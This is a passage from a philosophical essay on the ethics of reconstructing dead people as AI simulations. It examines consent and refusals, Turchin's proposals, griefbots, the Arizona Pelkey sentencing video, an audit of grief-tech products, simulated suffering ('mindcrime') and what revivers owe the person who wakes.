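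Waiting changes the calculation, because a revival can be postponed but not undone. Let *U* and *D* both equal 1, so that reviving everyone now does 40 units of harm. Suppose that after fifty years of further research the reviver can predict each person's answer correctly nine times in ten. Reviving only those predicted to agree would wake four refusers and leave six willing people dead, for a harm of 10. The other 54 willing people may have lost friends and relatives during the wait. If that loss counts for a tenth of a denied revival each, it adds 5.4, for a total of 15.4. Waiting could also mean that nobody ever gets revived, for instance because civilisation collapses, but on these numbers it is still the better choice unless the chance of that is above about 55 per cent.

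The numbers are invented, and if predictions never improve, waiting has only drawbacks. Under the new-person assumption, a reviver who waits for better records may also well make a different newcomer. McMahan notes in *Compensation for Wrongful Life* that parents who conceive at a different time to avoid a harmful condition will likewise have a different child. The later newcomer could be happier, but the delay would not benefit the one the reviver would have made earlier.

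A right to end the new life also matters. Suppose that 40 people in 100 would refuse revival, the other 60 would want it, and an unwanted revival counts as twice the harm of a denied one. Reviving everyone then does 80 units of harm, and reviving no one does 60. If the right to end the new life halves the harm to each refuser, reviving everyone does 40 units of harm and becomes the better policy. If it halves the harm for only half of the refusers, the two policies tie at 60. How much the right helps depends on why people refuse. It helps someone who fears being trapped in misery a lot, but does very little for someone who thinks suicide is a sin or who objected to waking at all.

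### Preventing a harm or giving a benefit

Seana Shiffrin would object to weighing unwanted revivals against welcome ones in this way. In a 1999 paper on whether children can have a complaint about having been born, she distinguished between harming someone to save him from a greater harm and harming him to give him a pure benefit, meaning a good that doesn't also prevent or remove a harm. A rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm if that is the only way to save him from a greater injury, but nobody may break it to give him a better memory, even if the memory would benefit him more than the broken arm would harm him.

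Shiffrin's best-known example is a rich man who wants to share his fortune with the people of a neighbouring island but has no way of asking them first. He drops gold bars from a plane, trying to avoid hitting anyone, but one bar breaks a man's arm. The injured man keeps the gold, which is worth millions, and may be better off overall. Shiffrin thinks the injured man still has a complaint, and that the donor owes him an apology and compensation.

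Whether reviving Edith is more like the rescue or the gold depends on one's view of death. On a common view, death harms people by depriving them of the good life they would otherwise have had. Edith died at fifty-two with a fifteen-year-old daughter, so revival seems to give back part of what she lost, and a reviver could justify some hardship on waking as necessary to repair a harm. But Edith is not suffering while she is dead. Someone who thinks the harm of her death is entirely in the past could say that the reviver is offering her an additional life rather than ending a bad condition. The rescue reading also seems weaker for a man who died at ninety-eight feeling that he had finished, so I don't expect one answer to cover everyone who has died.

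If the revived person is a new person, creating her doesn't rescue anyone. She is given a life with burdens, including the dead woman's grief and perhaps the dead woman's wish not to exist. On Shiffrin's account, any good in that life is a pure benefit, so her makers can't justify the burdens as they could in a rescue. They might be liable for those burdens even if she is glad to be alive.

An obvious reply is that all parents do this to their children. Shiffrin accepts that her argument makes having children morally less innocent than most people suppose, but she does not conclude that it is always wrong. A critic may instead take the comparison as a reason to doubt her principle. It seems permissible, for example, to scratch a stranger's hand if that is the only way to make him rich for life. The gold example may also be misleading, because the injured man already had a body and a right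 that others leave it alone, while a new person has no earlier condition for the reviver to disturb. If the distinction survives these objections, it gives revivers more freedom if the revived person is the one who died than if he is someone new.

### Waking people to ask them

A reviver could avoid much of this guesswork by waking each person briefly, explaining the situation, and letting her decide whether to continue. If a brief unwanted waking is only a tenth as bad as an unwanted revival, the total harm to the 40 refusers equals that of 4 unwanted revivals, far less than under any policy considered so far.

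Someone who didn't agree before dying can answer only after being revived. Suppose Edith wakes, meets her daughter and says she is glad. Her gladness is good evidence that her life is going well, and it can count as consent to whatever happens from then on, but it doesn't change the fact that she hadn't agreed to be revived. If she objects to having been revived, the reviver can honour her refusal only by letting a conscious woman die. She may find it hard to ask for that in front of her elderly daughter.

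The reviver has also shaped the person who answers, because Turchin's scheme fills gaps in the records at random and later upgrades the person. If the records don't show how much Edith feared change, the reviver might give her an adventurous temperament and then record her enthusiasm as consent. Even an honest reviver will end up with a uniformly grateful population if they treat every model that begs to be switched off as damaged and correct it.

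Some precautions would make the answers more trustworthy. The reviver could commit to a value for every doubtful setting before learning how it affects the answer, and leave the questioning to someone with no interest in the result. An outsider could also compare the rate of refusals with earlier predictions. If surveys had suggested that many people would refuse and nobody did, the reconstructions would probably be flawed.

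Using a model that isn't meant to be conscious doesn't solve the problem of consent. Turchin's method of direct extrapolation could produce the letter that Edith would have sent in reply. If the model feels nothing, its letter is only a prediction of what she would have said, so the reviver is still relying on hypothetical consent, with all its difficulties. But if the model does feel something, the reviver has already woken somebody to ask whether to wake her.

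If the revived person is a new person and not Edith, waking her and asking whether she consents is like asking a grown child whether she is glad to have been born. The new person can say whether she wants to go on living, but she can't give permission on Edith's behalf to use Edith's letters.

### People who said no

Turchin makes several suggestions about people who would refuse revival, and they are not very consistent with each other. The most cautious is to treat the attitude to revival as one of the reconstructed mind's settings and never to run a mind that opposes revival. This works if the records show what the person wanted. If they don't, the filter selects the possible versions of Edith that would accept. Everyone who wakes will then be willing, but the reviver still won't know whether the woman who died in 1950 was willing.

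Another suggestion, from Turchin, is to divide the person. Turchin says that people consist, or can be described as consisting, of many parts with different goals, and that not all the parts want to die. In extreme cases, an AI could separate the parts that want to live from those that want to disappear, keep the first group as one personality and turn the other off. For this to be acceptable, the parts must be real, the surviving part must still be the original person, and it must be right to let the wish to live override the wish to die. Ordinary ambivalence gives little support to that last condition. A patient who refuses an operation may also partly want it, but surgeons do not treat that partial wish as consent.

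The proposal also faces a dilemma. If the part that wants to disappear is separately conscious, the reviver has woken someone who asked to stay dead and then killed her. If it isn't, dividing the person amounts to deleting her refusal from the reconstruction, so her agreement is no evidence that she consented.

For people who object to being simulated at all, Turchin proposes unconscious stand-ins. If Edith's husband had refused, a figure with no inner life would play his part wherever he appeared in her history. This seems the most respectful of the proposals, but it works only if a mindless figure can take a husband's place for decades without making Edith's own reconstruction less accurate. Turchin observes that if an AI could predict people's states of mind without simulating them, it wouldn't need to simulate humanity. The stand-in might therefore be either too crude to replace Edith's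 husband or so detailed that nobody could be sure it felt nothing. The reviver would also still have to study his letters to build it, and the husband may have objected to that as much as to being revived.

Turchin's boldest suggestion is to override some people's stated refusals in favour of what they would want if they knew more. He argues that if there are many universes, some contain friendly AIs that respect refusals and others contain hostile AIs that do not. A woman who refuses revival because she fears a hostile AI therefore prevents only the friendly AIs from reviving her. This makes it more likely that, if she is revived at all, a hostile AI will have done it, so Turchin concludes that a friendly AI probably should not take her refusal literally.

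Suppose that 90 friendly AIs and 10 hostile ones would each revive her once if she accepted. 10 of her 100 revivals would then be hostile. If she refused, the friendly AIs would not revive her, and all 10 of her remaining revivals would be hostile. Her refusal would raise the hostile share from 10% to 100% without adding any hostile revivals.

So the argument works only if there are hostile AIs that ignore her wishes and she should care about the proportion of her revivals that go badly rather than the number. Caring about the proportion could be reasonable if each revival really is her and she should expect to wake as any one of them at random. It makes no sense under the new-person assumption, because then she never wakes and the friendly revivals are 90 other women. Even if she accepted every premise, the argument would apply only to refusals based on fear of a hostile AI. It would give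 a friendly AI no reason to override a woman who refused because she believed that one life was enough.

Another problem with overriding a refusal by extrapolation is that it assumes a person's better-informed wishes outrank their actual ones. A reviver who accepts this can turn almost any refusal into a yes by supposing that the person had failed to understand something. A limited version is easier to defend, in which the reviver corrects only a factual mistake that the person gave as the reason for refusing.

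### Deaths by suicide

Turchin discusses people who died by suicide together with those who were bored with life or objected to revival, and expects that in most cases the underlying problem, such as unrequited love, humiliation or intense pain, could be solved. He may be right about many of them, but suicide is different from refusing revival. Someone who wrote that she never wanted to come back was addressing the question, while someone who killed himself was trying to end the life he had, often during a crisis, and may never have thought about another.

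Doctors generally treat patients who arrive at hospital after a suicide attempt, partly because despair can distort judgement and can pass. Under the same-person assumption, similar reasoning suggests that a suicide should not by itself exclude anyone from revival. It is still a reason for caution. The reviver would need to know enough about the person to tell what made his life unbearable, and be able to relieve it. If someone made a considered decision to die at the end of a long illness and stated that he regarded his life as complete, that is much closer to an advance refusal.

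The point in a person's life that the reviver reconstructs also matters. Turchin's simulation records each mind as it was at death, which for many of these people would be the worst moment of their lives. A reviver could start from an earlier state, before the crisis, but this would leave out the months or years that followed. Under the new-person assumption, nobody is being rescued, so the reviver can't even appeal to rescue as a justification. The reviver would be giving a new person the memory of someone else's despair when they could have made a person without it.

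## Does an inaccurate or improved reconstruction wrong the original?

Even a reviver who had Edith's written permission could get her wrong. The woman who wakes might be spiteful, which Edith never was. She might reveal something Edith had kept from everyone. Or she might replace Edith so completely that the family remembers her voice and jokes instead of Edith's. These are separate complaints, and fixing one can make another worse. Better records would make a spiteful Edith less likely, but they would also expose more of her secrets, and a perfect likeness would most easily replace her in the family's memory.

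### Slandering the dead

In *Speaking of the Dead*, Scarre asks whether lies about dead people wrong them. Peter Shaffer's play *Amadeus* falsely portrays the composer Antonio Salieri as Mozart's jealous murderer, but Salieri cannot feel ashamed of it. Scarre rejects some easy explanations of why such a lie is wrong. Slander may hurt a dead man's widow, but that wrongs the widow rather than him. Nor does it help to call his reputation the victim, because attacking a reputation means attacking the person it belongs to.

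Scarre's own answer follows Pitcher and Feinberg in treating the living person as the victim. He imagines a Professor Jones who wants to be known as an honest scientist. After Jones dies, a jealous colleague, Dr Smith, persuades the world that he faked his data. Jones was therefore working all along for a reputation he was not going to have. Scarre accepts that the lie may not harm Jones if he never cared about his reputation after death. But he finds some support for Kant's view that the lie still wrongs Jones, because a damaging lie about any moral agent fails to respect that agent's status.

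Scarre concludes that the wrong does not lessen with time. All the victims were alive when they had the interests that were harmed, so Cleopatra has the same moral standing as Diana, Princess of Wales. People differ, though, in how far into the future their interests extend. Scarre thinks most people care about the opinion of those close to them and very little about that of strangers centuries later. If someone cares only about her family's good opinion, a slander harms her only if it reaches her family. A reviver who waits until everyone Edith cared about is dead might therefore avoid harming her in this way, but not if the reviver brings them back too. Her husband could then meet a spiteful woman who looks like his wife.

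The comparison with slander fits better if the revived person is someone new than if she is Edith. If she is someone new, her makers say something false about Edith when they introduce her as Edith, and they could avoid this by describing her honestly. Her spitefulness is not itself a false statement about Edith, any more than a daughter's would be. If she is Edith, their mistake has made Edith herself spiteful, which is more like injuring a patient, and no description of her will undo it.

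### Where the errors come from

Some griefbots already say things the person they imitate never said. In *Beloved Afterlives*, Shi and DiFranzo compare several examples. James Vlahos built his "Dadbot" from about twelve hour-long interviews with his dying father. It matched questions to stories, jokes and recordings, and sometimes it had no answer. Joshua Barbeau used a service called Project December to imitate his dead fiancée, Jessica Pereira, from old messages and a short description. A language model produced new sentences in her style, and the conversation didn't show which phrases were hers, which came from his description and which the model had invented. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a bot's silence can be informative because it shows where the person left no answer.

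The same problem arose in an Arizona court in 2025, at the sentencing of Gabriel Horcasitas, who had shot Christopher Pelkey dead in a road-rage confrontation in 2021. Pelkey's family played a video in which an AI likeness of him spoke of forgiveness and said that in another life the two men could have been friends. According to ABC News' *AI-generated video gave victim a voice at his killer's sentencing in Arizona*, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the script. The family wanted the maximum sentence, which suggests she was trying to express his views rather than theirs. The makers generated his appearance from a single picture, which they edited to remove his glasses and trim his beard. The judge said he "loved that AI" and imposed ten and a half years, eighteen months more than the prosecutors had requested.

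In September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the manslaughter conviction but ordered a new sentencing. Brown's *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair* (2026) explains that the judges accepted the genuine footage of Pelkey that the family had included, but objected that the synthetic part presented his sister's imagined statements as coming directly from him. The likeness had introduced itself as an AI recreation, but the judges held that this disclosure did not fix the problem. CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video* reports that prosecutors had argued the video represented Pelkey's character accurately. KJZZ's *AI video of his victim played during trial* (2026) reports that by the end of October they were appealing to the state Supreme Court.

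The ruling concerned the defendant's right to a fair hearing, so it does not settle whether anyone wronged Pelkey. It does show why people need to know which parts of a reconstruction rest on evidence, as well as that it is artificial. ABC15's *Arizona appeals court throws out sentence* reports that, at the same hearing, Pelkey's brother read out a statement Pelkey had written himself, which required no guesswork about his words.

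More data about Pelkey's life might not have helped. Jennifer Sellitti, New Jersey's top public defender, objected in Law360's *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* that a court cannot confirm whether he would still believe in forgiveness after being killed. Spitale and Germani (2025), in *The Making of Digital Ghosts*, similarly argue that dying might have changed his outlook and that no dataset could include that experience. Almost any revival would have this gap, since few people leave a record of what they thought in their last hours.

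### Who could object?

Shi and DiFranzo also audited 93 products to see what an outsider could find out about them. Some serve people mourning a person, some serve people mourning a pet, and the rest copy voices, faces or personalities and could be adapted to imitate the dead. A coder read each product's public pages, including its terms and help pages, and classed information as thin if it was missing, ambiguous, generic or available only on request.

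| Type of product (number audited) | Thin on who gave authority | Thin on how to object | Thin on deleting or exporting | Thin on sources of the likeness's words |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| For mourning a person (53) | 51 | 49 | 45 | 19 |
| For mourning a pet (17) | 17 | 15 | 12 | 6 |
| Adaptable to imitate the dead (23) | 14 | 18 | 20 | 19 |
| Total (93) | 82 | 82 | 77 | 44 |

Of the 93 products, 53 relied on the uploader's word that they were entitled to use the material. Only 11 described a clear process for reporting impersonation or getting something taken down, and 18 showed no way to object.

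These figures measure what companies publish, which may differ from what they do. The researchers opened no accounts and tested no deletion requests, so they could have missed good safeguards. They searched mainly in English, and one person did the primary coding. The pattern held when they dropped the 20 entries they trusted least, with consent information thin in 64 of the remaining 73. The audit is therefore good evidence that outsiders would struggle to challenge a likeness, but it shows little about how companies treat those who try.

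Shi and DiFranzo conclude that permission at the start is not enough. They argue that the authority to make a dead person speak is spread among the people, records, companies and audiences involved, and must stay traceable when an heir takes over, the company changes the model, or the likeness reaches the public. They propose that companies document who made a likeness and on what basis, and label its words as recorded, retrieved or inferred. A relative whose letters were used to make the likeness could demand a review but would have no automatic veto.

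They illustrate the need for this with the Chinese celebrity Qiao Renliang. In March 2024, videos circulated in which an AI likeness of him greeted his fans. His father said that nobody had consulted the family and that he wanted the video removed. According to later reports it was taken down, but Shi and DiFranzo could not verify its removal across the platforms. The father's distress is a reason to give relatives a way to object, but we can't infer from it what Qiao himself would have minded.

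Spitale and Germani's conditions for an ethical "digital ghost" would rule out most such likenesses. While alive, the person must have made their own informed decision to allow it. The ghost uses only material supplied for the purpose, always discloses that it is artificial, and serves private remembrance or grief. Heirs can pause or retire it, and it does not simulate new memories or develop beyond limits the person set. A ghost of Edith would fail these conditions because she never made such a decision.

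These rules are for software that nobody claims is conscious, and some would be terrible rules for a person. Heirs can retire a griefbot, but retiring a conscious woman would kill her. A ban on new memories helps keep a portrait faithful, but it would prevent Edith from learning her grandchildren's names. Traceability is easier to apply to a person. A reviver could record which letter supports each of Edith's traits, which relative supplied that letter, and which traits are only guesses.

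### Secrets and substitutes

Suppose a reviver infers from stray evidence that Edith loved a soldier at nineteen, that he died in the war, and that she never told her husband, and then includes this memory in the reconstruction. The reconstruction exposes her secret if the inference is right and tells a false story about her if it is wrong, and her family would have no way to tell which.

Scarre distinguishes avoiding lies from telling the whole truth about someone. He doubts that a civilised person should want a complete portrait with no regard for privacy. We sometimes need to know a living person's faults to protect ourselves, but that need usually ends when the person dies. He makes an exception where an innocent person would otherwise be blamed. Kant, by contrast, thought well-founded accusations against the dead remain proper. Neither position gives anyone a reason to reveal Edith's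 love for the soldier, which was not a fault.

Permission to read something does not settle this either. Spitale and Germani note that someone might let her family read her diary after her death and still object to an AI using it to generate statements in her name. A revived person can also answer questions that her diary does not cover. If the revived person is Edith, she can at least decide who else learns her secret, although the reviver already knows it and should keep it confidential, as a doctor would.

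If the revived person is someone new, she remembers Edith's secret as her own. It would be harsh to forbid her to talk about the soldier, her first love, but talking about him exposes Edith. On Scarre's account, the reviver can't dismiss Edith's interest in privacy just because she is dead, since she had that interest while alive, just as the newcomer now has an interest in speaking. The reviver created this conflict by including the soldier in the reconstruction, and might have avoided it by leaving him out.

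The complaint about replacement is harder to assess. *Digital Resurrection* (Rodríguez Reséndiz and Rodríguez Reséndiz, 2024) mentions the risk that Deep Nostalgia, a service launched in 2021 that animates old photographs of dead relatives, could create false memories. After a year with a likeness of Edith, her daughter might no longer know whether she heard a story from her mother in 1948 or from the likeness last spring. If someone else then interviewed the daughter to build another reconstruction, the first one's mistakes would pass into it.

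This doesn't obviously wrong Edith. A widower who remarries and thinks less often about his first wife doesn't wrong her, and people seem to have no general claim to a fixed place in anyone's memory. Edith's complaint would be stronger if her daughter mistook the likeness's inventions for memories of Edith, since that would also spread a false portrait. If the revived woman is Edith and the reconstruction is accurate, she has little to complain about, because no one else is taking her place.

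### Repairing people on purpose

A capable reviver could also deliberately depart from the evidence. For example, when a man has died at eighty-four after six years of dementia, an exact reconstruction of his final state would bring back his confusion, which hardly anyone would want. If the revived man is the same person as the one who died, removing the confusion resembles medical treatment. But the reviver may have no record of the memories that the disease destroyed, and would then have to invent them or start from the man as he was at seventy-eight. Starting from that age would erase his memory of a friendship he made in the nursing home.

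Trauma raises a similar difficulty. A soldier who relived a battle in nightmares every night could be revived without the nightmares but with his memory of the battle. Deleting the memory as well would give him more peace, but he might no longer understand why he left the army or whom he had been mourning since. The more the reviver removes, the less the revived man resembles the original, who may never have asked for help.

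Or suppose that Edith used to hit her daughter. An exact reconstruction would be likely to hit people too. But a gentle Edith with no memory of the violence could not apologise for it, and her daughter would have to hear her sincerely deny it. An Edith who remembered everything but had lost her violent temper could apologise, though her daughter might still wonder whether to credit the apology to her mother or to the reviver.

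A reasonable rule is to change only what would stop the revived person from making her own decisions, and to leave the rest to her. The man with dementia cannot choose treatment until it has worked, so the reviver has to choose for him. The soldier can decide about his memories once he is awake, though he may have some bad nights first. Edith could also decide about her temper, provided her daughter was safe in the meantime.

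A person's earlier wishes may justify going further. If Edith resolved every January to control her temper, a reviver who calmed it would give her something she had wanted. Her daughter's wish for a gentler mother does not carry the same authority. Even Edith's resolution leaves some doubt, because she may have wanted to master her temper herself rather than have someone remove it.

Traces, however, often leave no exact version to restore. Edith's last letters might be sharp because she was cruel or because she was in pain. Always choosing the kinder reading would flatter her, while choosing at random might give her a cruelty she never had. A reviver could require stronger evidence for cruelty than for kindness, since wrongly making her cruel would hurt her and everyone around her. The reviver should admit that this would make the reconstruction slightly less accurate on average.

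The case for fidelity is much weaker if the revived person is someone new rather than the original. The makers would then be giving her dementia, nightmares or a violent temper solely to make her resemble a dead person, without giving anyone their life back. If they leave these traits out, they can usually answer the original's complaint about misrepresentation by stating what they changed, but it is much harder to justify the nightmares to the newcomer if they include them.

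### Which age, and whose choice?

Edith's relatives remember her at different ages. Her sister might want the twenty-year-old back, and her husband the woman he married. Her daughter remembers only the last years. An Edith restored at thirty would not know her daughter, who was born later. Turchin's mild standard of likeness allows the loss of one year's memories, and this Edith would have lost twenty-two years of them.

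Edith's body need not match the age of her memories. She could keep her memories up to fifty-two and have a healthy thirty-year-old's body, if the technology allowed it. That suggests reviving people by default from the latest stage at which their minds were reasonably healthy. They would keep most of their relationships and could still choose to forget something later. This default can be a problem for people who changed greatly near the end. Someone who joined a cult at sixty might be grateful to wake as she was at fifty-nine, although a woman who left a religious order at sixty might be appalled to wake as a nun.

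Rodríguez Reséndiz and Rodríguez Reséndiz ask whether the users of such services may select the traits and memories they prefer, and whether the result would still be authentic. They also ask whether a complete reconstruction would be right if the dead person had wanted some of the data deleted beforehand. They leave these questions open.

The original's instructions should carry the most weight, but what they can justify depends on whether the revived person is the original. If she is Edith, following a request to omit the soldier would leave her ignorant of part of her own life, and she might later regret it. If she is someone new, the request only limits what a successor learns about Edith, and there is much less reason to refuse it. Relatives can say what they remember and object to the use of their own letters. They have a weaker claim to choose her character, because she has to live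 with it and they may prefer a version that is easier to love.

### Memories of things that never happened

A revived person with invented memories is misled about her own past, whereas a false portrait misleads the people who see it. If the reviver picks Edith's first love at random, as in Turchin's scheme, the woman who wakes may grieve for someone Edith never met. A griefbot could tell the same story, but as far as its makers know, it has no mind to deceive.

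Edith's letters come to about half a megabyte, and Turchin guesses that the distinctive part of a person's memory takes up ten megabytes. The letters could therefore supply at most a twentieth of it, even if everything in them were distinctive. Other traces would add something, but most of the rest would be inferred, invented or left blank.

Leaving gaps in her memory is more honest, but a woman with very few memories of her marriage might hardly be able to function as Edith. The reviver could instead fill the gaps and tell her which memories have evidence behind them, applying to memory the distinction that *Beloved Afterlives* draws for speech. She would then know that the wedding is on record and the honeymoon is a guess. Both might still feel equally real to her, and she might keep acting on the guess despite knowing it is one.

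If the reconstruction is a new person, even perfect accuracy would not remove the deception, because the documented wedding would still be Edith's. The new person could have a true picture of Edith's past and still be wrong about her own, unless someone told her that she had only just come into existence.

Invented memories can also wrong third parties. If the reviver's guesswork leaves Edith with a false memory of her brother-in-law stealing from her, she will slander him while believing she is telling the truth. On Scarre's view, the victim would be a real man who may have spent his life trying to be honest. Whoever filled the gap in her memory without telling her would be at fault.

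## What would be owed to a person who wakes in a changed world?

A resurrectional simulation would leave fewer gaps in Edith's memory to fill with guesses, because a simulated Edith would grow up, marry and die much as the original did. However, someone would have to live through everything Edith did, including her worst suffering.

### Pain caused by the method

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "mindcrime" for harm that an AI does to conscious beings inside its own computations. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively suggest that regulators may have to monitor even an AI's private thoughts, because it could create and abuse such beings there. The AI need not intend cruelty. Arbital's *Mindcrime* explains that the problem arises naturally if the best model for predicting people is detailed enough to be a person. A resurrectional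 simulation needs models this detailed because it is meant to produce minds that can go on living afterwards.

Turchin quotes a critic, MakoYass, who points out that most of the lives people have lived were pretty miserable. The builder of Turchin's simulation would also have to make sure that the misery happened, because its AI steers the simulated history towards known events. If the Europe of 1914 stayed at peace, the AI would have to intervene until war broke out. The builder couldn't claim merely to have failed to prevent the war, as a bystander might.

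Bostrom and Shulman hold that running a program twice produces twice as much conscious experience as running it once, other things being equal. Suppose the builder abandons every run in which Edith, at thirty-three, fails to write something like the real letter of 1931, and only one run in a thousand passes. The other 999 women will have lived a total of about 33,000 years, including illness and heartbreak, before the builder switches them off. If simulated people are conscious, these women have as good a claim to go on living as the one whose letter matched. The builder could instead correct a single run as it proceeds, but that would mean rewriting a living woman's mind whenever she did something Edith hadn't done.

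Turchin proposes turning off experience whenever pain passes a threshold and writing an approximation of its effects into the sufferer's mind. He would set the threshold at a level most people never reach, such as the pain of dying in flames, so that the gaps would leave most people's identities intact. This would leave most suffering in place, and the simulated Edith would still have toothache and grieve. A lower threshold would spare her more pain, but more of her character would be guesswork. Turchin accepts that anyone who wants an exact copy of himself must relive all the suffering of his life, and that not everyone would agree to this even for immortality in something like paradise.

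He gives the example of someone who has to decide, after a night of toothache, whether to pay for an implant. No historical record shows what the person chose. Simulating the night would reveal the choice, but the AI could skip the night and choose at random. Wrong guesses would accumulate. Even if the AI guessed each skipped decision correctly nine times in ten, it would have a 59 per cent chance of getting five out of five right and only a 12 per cent chance of getting twenty out of twenty. Some wrong guesses would hardly matter, and the AI might be able to correct others from an old dental bill.

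The remedy also faces the same difficulty as Turchin's unconscious stand-ins. An AI that could work out the effects of agony without simulating it might not need the simulation at all. The proposal therefore makes sense only if the AI can predict the aftermath of one terrible night but not of fifty years. That is possible, since a doctor may know that a burned child will fear fire without knowing whom she will marry. But fear of fire is only a rough description of the aftermath, and a more exact prediction might require a model that feels the pain.

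Bostrom and Shulman suggest another way to portray suffering without causing it. A contented digital actor could play a character in pain, as human actors do, provided the performance doesn't create an inner character who really suffers. Such actors could perhaps fill the streets of Edith's town. They couldn't play Edith, because the reviver is trying to recover her inner life.

If the revived person is the original, the repeated pain is like a painful operation undergone for the sake of a longer life, except that nobody asked her and it lasts fifty-two years. The pain is harder to excuse if the revived person is someone new. She also gets the life that follows, but her makers could have given her a good life without first making her live through a dead woman's pain.

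### Waking up among strangers

A person could be reconstructed painlessly and still suffer in the life that follows. Philosophers have mostly discussed this in connection with cryonics. In *Cryoethics*, Shaw (2009) considers the objection that there is no point in coming back once all your friends and family are dead. He replies that some of them might choose cryonics too, that people who expect death to be oblivion are likely to prefer a friendless life to it, and that a revived person can make new friends and perhaps find descendants of her old family.

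Shaw is answering someone who is deciding whether to sign up, but Edith made no such decision. If a friendless life is better than none, she may have reason to be glad of it, but it doesn't follow that her reviver may leave her friendless. *The case for cryonics* (Moen, 2015) argues that even a small chance of success can make cryonics rational, because burial and cremation make death certain. This argument is also about people choosing for themselves. They may accept long odds, but a reviver who is choosing for Edith should be more careful.

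Shaw concedes that revived people would have no money and possibly no useful skills, but adds that these challenges would at least keep them from being bored. He also thinks the press might hound the first few. Minerva (2021), in *Cryonics*, raises a more basic worry: people in the distant future may have cognitive or biological tools that someone from the remote past lacks, which could make life among them unbearable. Edith could learn new manners and a new trade, but she could not learn to follow a conversation between people who think ten times as fast as she does.

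She might also find the new world morally repellent, and its inhabitants might feel the same about her. A respectable woman of 1950 could hold views about race or marriage that appal her great-grandchildren, and she could be shocked by how they treat their old people. The shock would be greater for someone from a slave-owning society, especially if the reviver had also woken the slaves. Her hosts needn't put up with abuse, but they should remember that she formed her opinions among people who shared them, and that she may occasionally be right.

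Story (2024), in *Cryonics*, doubts that anyone can judge in advance whether life after revival would be good for them. Waking in the distant future would probably be a transformative experience, one that teaches a person what something is like and changes what they want. The usual example is having a first child. Story argues that someone living in 400 BCE could not have judged with any confidence whether life in the United States today would benefit them, even if it would have. A reviver could judge somewhat better by learning from people already revived. This advantage would grow with each revival, but it would not exist for the first.

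Refugees go through part of this, often losing their home, occupation and standing all at once, and Shaw describes the revived as "refugees" from another time. But a refugee may be able to phone her relatives, other exiles remember the same streets, and she may one day go home, while Edith cannot return to 1950. Many refugees have also fled violence, which does lasting damage of its own, so their distress is a poor measure of Edith's.

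A man who leaves prison after thirty years also faces unfamiliar machines and prices, and his parents may have died. But he has usually followed events through visits, letters and television, and he has aged along with everyone he knew. Some of his difficulties come from prison routines and from employers who distrust his record, neither of which would affect Edith.

The closest comparison is with patients who recover from long disorders of consciousness, because they have missed the years in between. Terry Wallis lost the ability to speak after a car crash in Arkansas in 1984. His baby daughter had grown up by the time he began speaking again in 2003, and he believed that Ronald Reagan was still president. The comparison is imperfect because Wallis had severe brain damage that affected his memory, while a well-made Edith could learn normally. Another difference is that Wallis had a mother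 who was still visiting him.

These cases don't show what proportion of revived people would adjust, but they do suggest that ignorance of recent history is easier to remedy than lost time with family. Anyone could tell Wallis who was president, but he had still missed his daughter's childhood.

### Can she complain about having been made?

If the woman who wakes is Edith, she can compare her new life with having stayed dead, and blame the reviver if it is worse. If she is someone new, her complaint faces what Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. Parfit imagined a fourteen-year-old girl who decides to have a child at once and, because she is so young, gives the child a bad start in life. If she had waited, she would have had a different child, from a different egg and sperm. So her actual child, whose life is still worth living, can't say that waiting would have been better for him.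 Most people still think she should have waited, but it is hard to say whom she has wronged.

The newcomer is in a similar position. Suppose she has Edith's grief, few friends and no trade, but on the whole finds life worth living. She would not exist if the reviver had left Edith's letters alone, so the reviver can claim that no other choice would have been better for her. The reviver can't use this defence if her life isn't worth living.

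In *Euthanasia and Cryothanasia*, Minerva and Sandberg (2017) discuss a cryonics patient who wakes with no memory of her past. They think the earlier person would in a sense be dead, and the new one would presumably have a life worth living. They call this a partial failure, but no worse than death. That may be the right judgment of the risk the patient took, but it doesn't tell us what the new person, who never chose that risk, could demand.

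One solution is to judge the outcome without asking whether anyone was harmed. If the reviver could have made a happier person instead, the outcome is worse than it might have been, even if it is worse for nobody. Parfit suggested such a principle for choices that don't affect how many people will exist. The principle explains why the reviver chose badly, but it gives the newcomer no claim to an apology or to help.

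She might do better to dispute how much of her misfortune was necessary for her to exist. A child's existence depends on a particular egg and sperm, but a computed mind has no equivalent starting point. If the reviver had removed a single nightmare from the file before running it, the woman who woke would plausibly have been the same newcomer. Turchin's strict standard of likeness tolerates as much change as happens overnight, and if we borrow it as a test of identity, she can complain about the nightmare. A reviver who insists that every edit would have produced somebody else has to deny that even the most trivial correction could have benefited her, which is hard to believe. This reply covers only small faults, because the more deeply the reviver's choices shaped her, the easier it is to say that she couldn't have existed without them.

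Another reply relies on what she can claim once she exists. Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who conceive a child only because a rich man has paid them to hand it over as a slave. The child owes his existence to the contract and may have a life worth living, but it would be absurd for the owner to cite those facts as a reason for keeping him, since freeing him would make him better off and he would still be the same person. The non-identity problem may likewise justify a reviver's decision to create the newcomer, but it doesn't excuse neglecting her afterwards. If her makers never intended to look after her, she can also object that they created a claim they had already decided to ignore.

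Bostrom and Shulman apply a similar view to digital minds generally. They think a mind's original developer, and anyone who causes a particular copy of it to exist, must consider its welfare if it has moral status. They also note that parents have two reasons not to harm a child, the child's moral status and their special obligation as its parents. Firms and governments that create minds may lack a parent's sympathies, so Bostrom and Shulman want regulation to prevent the creation of minds that wouldn't have adequately good lives.

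Revivers would, in one respect, owe the newcomer more than parents owe a child, and they would have less authority over her. Because they chose to model her on Edith, she would arrive adapted to a world that no longer exists, whereas a child grows up adapted to the world around it. She would also be an adult, so although her makers would have to support her, they would not be entitled to run her life the way parents choose a child's school and bedtime.

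If the woman who wakes is Edith, her makers' duties come from having taken charge of her. A doctor can usually leave once a patient is out of danger, because the patient has a home, a family and money to return to. Edith needed nothing while she was dead, but reviving her has left her needing almost everything, so her makers' duties continue after she wakes.

### What the reviver should provide

She needs the truth, since every decision she makes will depend on it. That includes the date, who has died, how the reviver made her and which of her memories are guesses. The reviver should also tell her that people disagree about whether she is Edith, and that nobody knows the answer.

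But telling her everything in the first hour could be cruel. Turchin compares the slow teaching in his simulated afterlife to going back to school. A slow pace is reasonable, but surroundings designed to look like her religion's heaven are not, because a woman who believes she is in heaven may agree to whatever the angels propose. A good nurse is a workable model. If Edith asks for her husband, the nurse can suggest sitting down before they talk about him, but shouldn't say that he is on his way. Anyone who asks directly whether she has died should get an honest answer.

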